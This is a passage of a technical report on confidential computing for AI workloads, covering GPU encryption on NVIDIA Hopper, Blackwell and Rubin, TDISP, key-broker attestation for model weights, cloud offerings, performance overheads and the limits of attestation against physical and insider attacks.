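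Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. NVIDIA's documents described this feature before customers could use it. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper from August 2025 describes up to eight Blackwell GPUs sharing a confidential VM over encrypted links, but the release notes from the same month limit each VM to one GPU and call the restriction temporary. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200 GPUs worked with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security* post now lists the feature for its B200 and B300 servers, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software include the B200 with several GPUs.

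Memory protection varies by product. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card, has memory chips outside the GPU, where an attacker could reach the wiring more easily. According to the 2025 release notes, the card encrypts data traveling between the GPU and those chips.

The evidence for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is an announcement. In January 2026, NVIDIA presented the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026), a news report, describes the rack as encrypting every bus, including the NVLink connections. This would extend confidential computing from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security* post names only Blackwell products.

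### Replacing the bounce buffer with TDISP

With the bounce buffer, the VM's software must encrypt and copy everything it sends, and NVIDIA's programmers must decide which data to protect on each path. The exposed metadata shows how easily some data can be left unprotected. With TDISP, the hardware encrypts the whole link and the GPU works directly in the VM's private memory.

AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. In the published design, a confidential VM admits a device as follows.

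1. The AMD Secure Processor, a security processor inside the CPU chip, opens an SPDM session with a security module in the device.
2. The two agree on keys for Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), a PCI standard for encrypting and authenticating traffic on the link. Switches between the CPU and the device see only ciphertext.
3. The device locks its configuration.
4. The VM examines the device's certificates and measurements, along with a report of where its registers appear in memory.
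5. If the VM accepts the device, the Secure Processor records which VM it belongs to in a table that the hypervisor cannot change.
6. Each time the device accesses memory, the CPU looks up this record and applies the same page-ownership check that it applies to the VM itself.

The VM could then keep its command queues in private memory, where the host cannot read them. This should remove much of the metadata leakage that Gu and colleagues found, but it may not remove the timing differences.

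TDISP needs a compatible CPU and GPU with supporting firmware and drivers, and any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass IDE traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one passage as an option for Blackwell with a compatible CPU and supported software, and in another as a future feature. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell still used only bounce buffers as of driver 590. The notes for a later driver, NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)*, include a fix for "bounce-buffer CC modes", so bounce buffers remain in use. There appears to be no public confirmation that an NVIDIA GPU runs customers' jobs with TDISP.

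Linux support was also unfinished in the first half of 2026. Developers had divided the work into four phases: link encryption, locking and accepting a device, direct access to private memory, and attestation. Initial support for link encryption arrived in Linux 6.19 in February. That month, Kardashevskiy's patch series *PCI/TSM* (2026) proposed code for the second phase on AMD processors. In April, Kardashevskiy had a device reading and writing private memory through TDISP, but only in an experimental version of the kernel with "some little hacks".

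### Graphcore's prototype without a CPU TEE

TDISP still requires a trusted VM on the CPU. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes ITX, a prototype that works without one. Graphcore, a British maker of AI accelerators, and researchers at Microsoft built it by adding a root of trust and encryption engines to Graphcore's chip. The owners of the model and data encrypt them in advance, and the host CPU passes along ciphertext that only an attested accelerator can decrypt. This is the single-TEE arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, and the verifier has no CPU evidence to check.

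The approach suits Graphcore's chip because its compiler prepares the program before the job starts, so the host mainly has to deliver data. An NVIDIA GPU depends on a driver that issues commands throughout the job and needs a trusted place to run. Gu and colleagues also note that designers of other accelerators can generally change the hardware more freely than researchers working with commercial GPUs.

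Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX on training, where the data's owners can encrypt whole datasets beforehand. A chat service has to convert each prompt into numbers for the model and convert the output back into text. Servers usually do this on the CPU, so a chat service built on ITX would need a second TEE unless it moved that work to the user's device or the accelerator.

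## How well do cloud services protect model weights and data in use?

A cloud service has to combine the CPU's evidence with the GPU's and make access to the secret data depend on the result, usually by controlling the release of a decryption key. The company from the earlier example can upload encrypted weights to a provider it distrusts, because they are useless without the key. The company leaves the key with a key broker, a service that releases secrets only to machines that satisfy a written policy.

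### Releasing the key to the weights

Red Hat (2026) describes such a broker for OpenShift, its platform for running applications in the cloud. The company could use it as follows.

1. The company encrypts the weights on its own premises, uploads them to the provider's storage and puts the key in a broker outside the provider's control.
2. The provider starts a confidential VM with a GPU. A small agent in the VM's startup image contacts the broker, which replies with a challenge.
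3. The agent collects the CPU's and the GPU's evidence and sends both to the broker.
4. The broker's attestation service checks the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
5. A policy engine compares the results with reference values and issues a signed token that rates each chip.
6. The agent asks for the key. The broker applies a second policy to the token and, by default, refuses unless both chips passed.
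7. Software in the VM uses the key to decrypt the weights in private memory, then sends them to the GPU over the encrypted PCIe route.

The customer must supply the CPU's reference values, since Red Hat's list starts empty. The default policy needs no reference values for the GPU and accepts NVIDIA's verification result.

Intel's Trust Authority service offers a similar combined check (Intel, 2026). Intel verifies the evidence from a TDX machine, NVIDIA verifies up to eight GPUs per request, and the customer gets one token with both results. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, so a new server could not obtain its key. Intel can use a local GPU verifier instead, but that verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

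The company also needs CPU-side measurements that cover the driver. The GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads but not the driver itself, according to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test by the security firm CENSUS of an H100 with TDX on Google Cloud. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session while the GPU correctly reported approved firmware.

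CENSUS also considered a design without a broker, in which the VM creates its own disk key and seals it to a virtual security chip. The chip returns the key only if the VM starts in the same measured state. This needs no network connection, but the company cannot revoke the key, whereas a broker would let it refuse the VM's next request. Neither method takes back a key that a running VM already holds.

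### What a user must check before sending a prompt

The hospital takes no part in the key release and needs its own evidence. CENSUS built a client that makes the necessary checks before uploading anything.

1. The client sends a nonce to the server program in the VM. The server creates a key pair and a certificate, and puts the nonce and the certificate's hash into the CPU's report.
2. The client checks the report's signature and nonce, and compares its measurements with known good values.
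3. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate. An operator who redirected the connection to another machine would not have the private key.
4. Over this connection, the server confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and not in developer mode, runs the GPU's attestation and returns a token. The client validates the token with NVIDIA's service and applies its own policy.
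5. The client uploads its data over the same connection.

The server chooses the nonce for the GPU's report, so the client has to trust the server's code, which the client can check only through the CPU's measurements. Google has released open-source tools for encrypting prompts and responses end to end, according to *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement.

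Protecting the prompt is harder than protecting the weights. The company chose the software in the VM, so it only needs to check that the measurement matches. The hospital also has to consider that the company might approve a server that logs prompts, and that server would pass attestation. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) likewise says that "confidential hardware alone does not exclude authorized applications or tenant administrators."

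The hospital therefore needs an audit of the approved code, or published source code that produces the same measurement. The company can publish its server code and still keep the weights secret, because the server loads them as data. In its test, CENSUS could reproduce some of the VM's measurements exactly from a public Linux image. Google let customers verify the VM's startup firmware but did not publish the firmware's source code.

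Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, around this problem. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a public log, and a user's device encrypts each request only to servers whose measurements appear there. Apple built the system on its own chips, but Apple and Google are working to extend it to Google Cloud with Intel TDX, according to thenote.app's *Verifiable, private AI*, a summary of a Google announcement. The design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers both weights and prompts, but it sets out principles for such a service and doesn't describe one in operation.

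### Azure, Google Cloud and the one-GPU limit

| Service | GPU | CPU protection | GPUs per machine | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | H100 NVL, 94 GB | AMD SEV-SNP | 1 | Generally available |
| Azure Confidential Bare Metal | Rubin | NVIDIA Vera CPU | 4 in the demonstration | Technology preview |
| Google A3 High | H100 | Intel TDX | 1 | Generally available, 3 zones |
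| Google G4 | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | AMD SEV | 1 | Generally available, 36 zones |

Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) introduced the Azure H100 machine, and its *NCCads H100 v5 series* gives the current specification. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists the two Google machines and states that confidential VMs don't support TPUs. The G4 became generally available on August 7, 2026, according to Google Cloud's release notes. Customers have to turn on the GPU's confidential mode themselves after creating a Google VM (Google Cloud, *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*). Azure and Google Cloud were the only clouds offering confidential H100s in production in September 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025).

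The G4's CPU protection is weaker than SEV-SNP because it uses SEV, the original version of AMD's technology, which encrypts a VM's memory but lacks the page-ownership table that SEV-SNP added. A hostile hypervisor therefore has more room to tamper with the VM's memory, even if it cannot read the memory directly.

Customers of either cloud depend on NVIDIA to verify the GPU but have more choice over who verifies the CPU. Slides by Russinovich (2026) of Microsoft show services that use Microsoft's verifier, Azure Attestation, and keep their keys in a Microsoft-managed security module. This is convenient, but a customer who wants to exclude Microsoft still has to trust its verifier. On Google Cloud, customers can use Intel's Trust Authority as an independent verifier in Confidential Space, Google's service for running attested workloads.

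Customers also need to check an outside verifier's results. CENSUS warns that a customer who accepts Intel's token without comparing it with the original evidence is trusting Intel's service instead of the hardware. During the tests, CENSUS found a bug in the service that illustrated this risk, and reported it to Intel. CENSUS also concluded that Intel could in principle sign a false CPU report that passes every certificate check, but considered this unlikely.

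Model size is the larger practical limit. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, more than any of the single-GPU machines can hold. Hopper and Blackwell both have confidential modes for several GPUs, but none of the generally available machines in the table use them. Google does not support joining its confidential GPU machines into clusters. Chrapek and colleagues report that links between single-GPU confidential VMs reach only 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s without the protection.

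Microsoft's technology preview, announced in November 2026, is meant to remove this limit. It uses NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, but the demonstration used a single four-GPU unit and a 397-billion-parameter model. A local verifier checked evidence from the platform, the host's kernel and all four GPUs. The customer rents the whole machine without the provider's hypervisor and must secure the host operating system, which becomes part of the trusted software. *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, 2026) describes confidential computing across a whole rack as work in progress.

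### What the protection costs

Published slowdowns from confidential computing range from about 1% to more than 100%, depending mainly on how often data moves between the CPU and GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested ordinary text generation on Azure's H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 as it switched repeatedly between three models. Asad and Grunseid tested Blackwell B200s, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested two other Blackwell GPUs, the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000.

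| Study | Hardware | Workload | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD CPU | Llama2 7B | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Swapping three models of 7–8 billion parameters | 31–41% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned software | 1.5% lower throughput |
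| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% overhead |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Intel TDX | GPT-OSS-120B at a limited request rate | 1.1% lower throughput |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Intel TDX | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 27.6% lower throughput |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Intel TDX | Restoring a saved KV cache, Qwen2.5-3B | 131% longer wait for the first token |

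Confidential mode hardly slows arithmetic inside the GPU. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed. But sustained transfers from the CPU, which pass through the bounce buffer, fell from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s. Small transfers slow down most because each has a fixed setup time, regardless of size. A GPU can normally copy data while it computes, but in confidential mode, copies within one program run one after another, and the CPU waits for each to finish.

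A language model generates text one token at a time, and the CPU sends the GPU new instructions at each step. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, which gives a simple estimate:

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

Running a 9-billion-parameter model took about 185 commands per step, so the formula predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.51. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands as one CUDA graph, which the CPU submits all at once. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

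Yin and Wang traced most of the loss in their test to small memory copies rather than to commands. The two studies used different GPUs and software, so both explanations may be right. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the lost throughput in Yin and Wang's test, and a redesigned loader cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. Their figures mostly come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

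Encrypting NVLink also slows jobs that use several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured 10–18% lower bandwidth and found that small writes between GPUs took about four times as long. They attribute all the training overhead to this traffic.

A confidential GPU may not be worth using for small jobs. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as an Intel CPU running Llama2 7B under TDX. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared once the server handled about 128 requests together.

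TDISP should remove much of the transfer overhead. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (2026) reports a demonstration at up to 400 gigabits per second, but it used Azure Boost, Microsoft's hardware for network and storage traffic, rather than a GPU.

### Links between GPUs that tenants cannot attest

Yin and Wang also tested whether several customers could share a server with eight B300s. They ran two confidential VMs at once, and each saw only its own two GPUs. Within a VM, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s.

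However, the host decides how the GPUs connect. A program called Fabric Manager divides them among customers and sets the routing tables in the NVLink switches. A customer can verify the CPU, the GPUs and their confidential mode, and can see whether the links appear healthy. The attestation evidence doesn't identify the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables, so the customer has to trust the provider for these.

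Yin and Wang describe a gap in the evidence and do not report an attack. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, which should keep misdirected data unreadable, but the customer has no proof of where the data went. They suggest running Fabric Manager in its own attested VM and signing the routing tables. A confidential VM with a single GPU on PCIe does not have this problem.

### Physical attacks on the CPU

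In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the memory of current Intel and AMD servers. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record encrypted traffic between the CPU and its DDR5 memory, and recovered secret keys from that traffic, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. Two attacks published shortly before, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted older DDR4 memory.

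Someone who holds a CPU's attestation key can sign a report for a confidential VM that does not exist. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential mode without breaking the GPU, because the GPU relies on the CPU's TEE. A customer could receive valid-looking evidence while the job ran unprotected. In the company's case, a forged report could cause the key broker to release the key to the weights.

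The attack requires physical access to the server and administrator control of its software. An outside hacker would rarely have both, but a cloud provider does. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks fall outside their threat models, and AMD said it planned no fix. The Confidential Computing Consortium considers bus interception in scope.

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone notices the theft. Until then, customers depend on the provider's locks, cameras and staff controls, which the chips' attestation does not cover.

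### Threats that attestation does not stop

An approved inference server can have flaws, just as approved firmware can, and it takes requests from outside. An attacker who exploits a flaw to run code gains access inside the TEE, where memory encryption no longer protects the weights and data. The broker would keep releasing keys to new copies of the flawed server until the company changed its policy.

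Insiders at the company can also get around the system. An employee with access to the weights before they were encrypted could have kept a copy. Whoever controls the broker's policy could approve a new program that exports the weights. Requiring several people to approve each change would make this harder, but the hardware cannot detect a malicious change that has been authorized.

Finally, customers can learn about a model from its answers, which the service has to deliver in readable form. They can train an imitation on the answers and sometimes recover part of the original model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) extracted one full layer of weights from each of two small OpenAI models through the public interface, for less than $20.

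Companies usually defend against such copying by limiting requests and monitoring them for suspicious patterns. Monitoring is harder when the service hides prompts from the company. The company could run its monitoring software inside the TEE, but the hospital would then have to verify that this software does not pass on the hospital's records.
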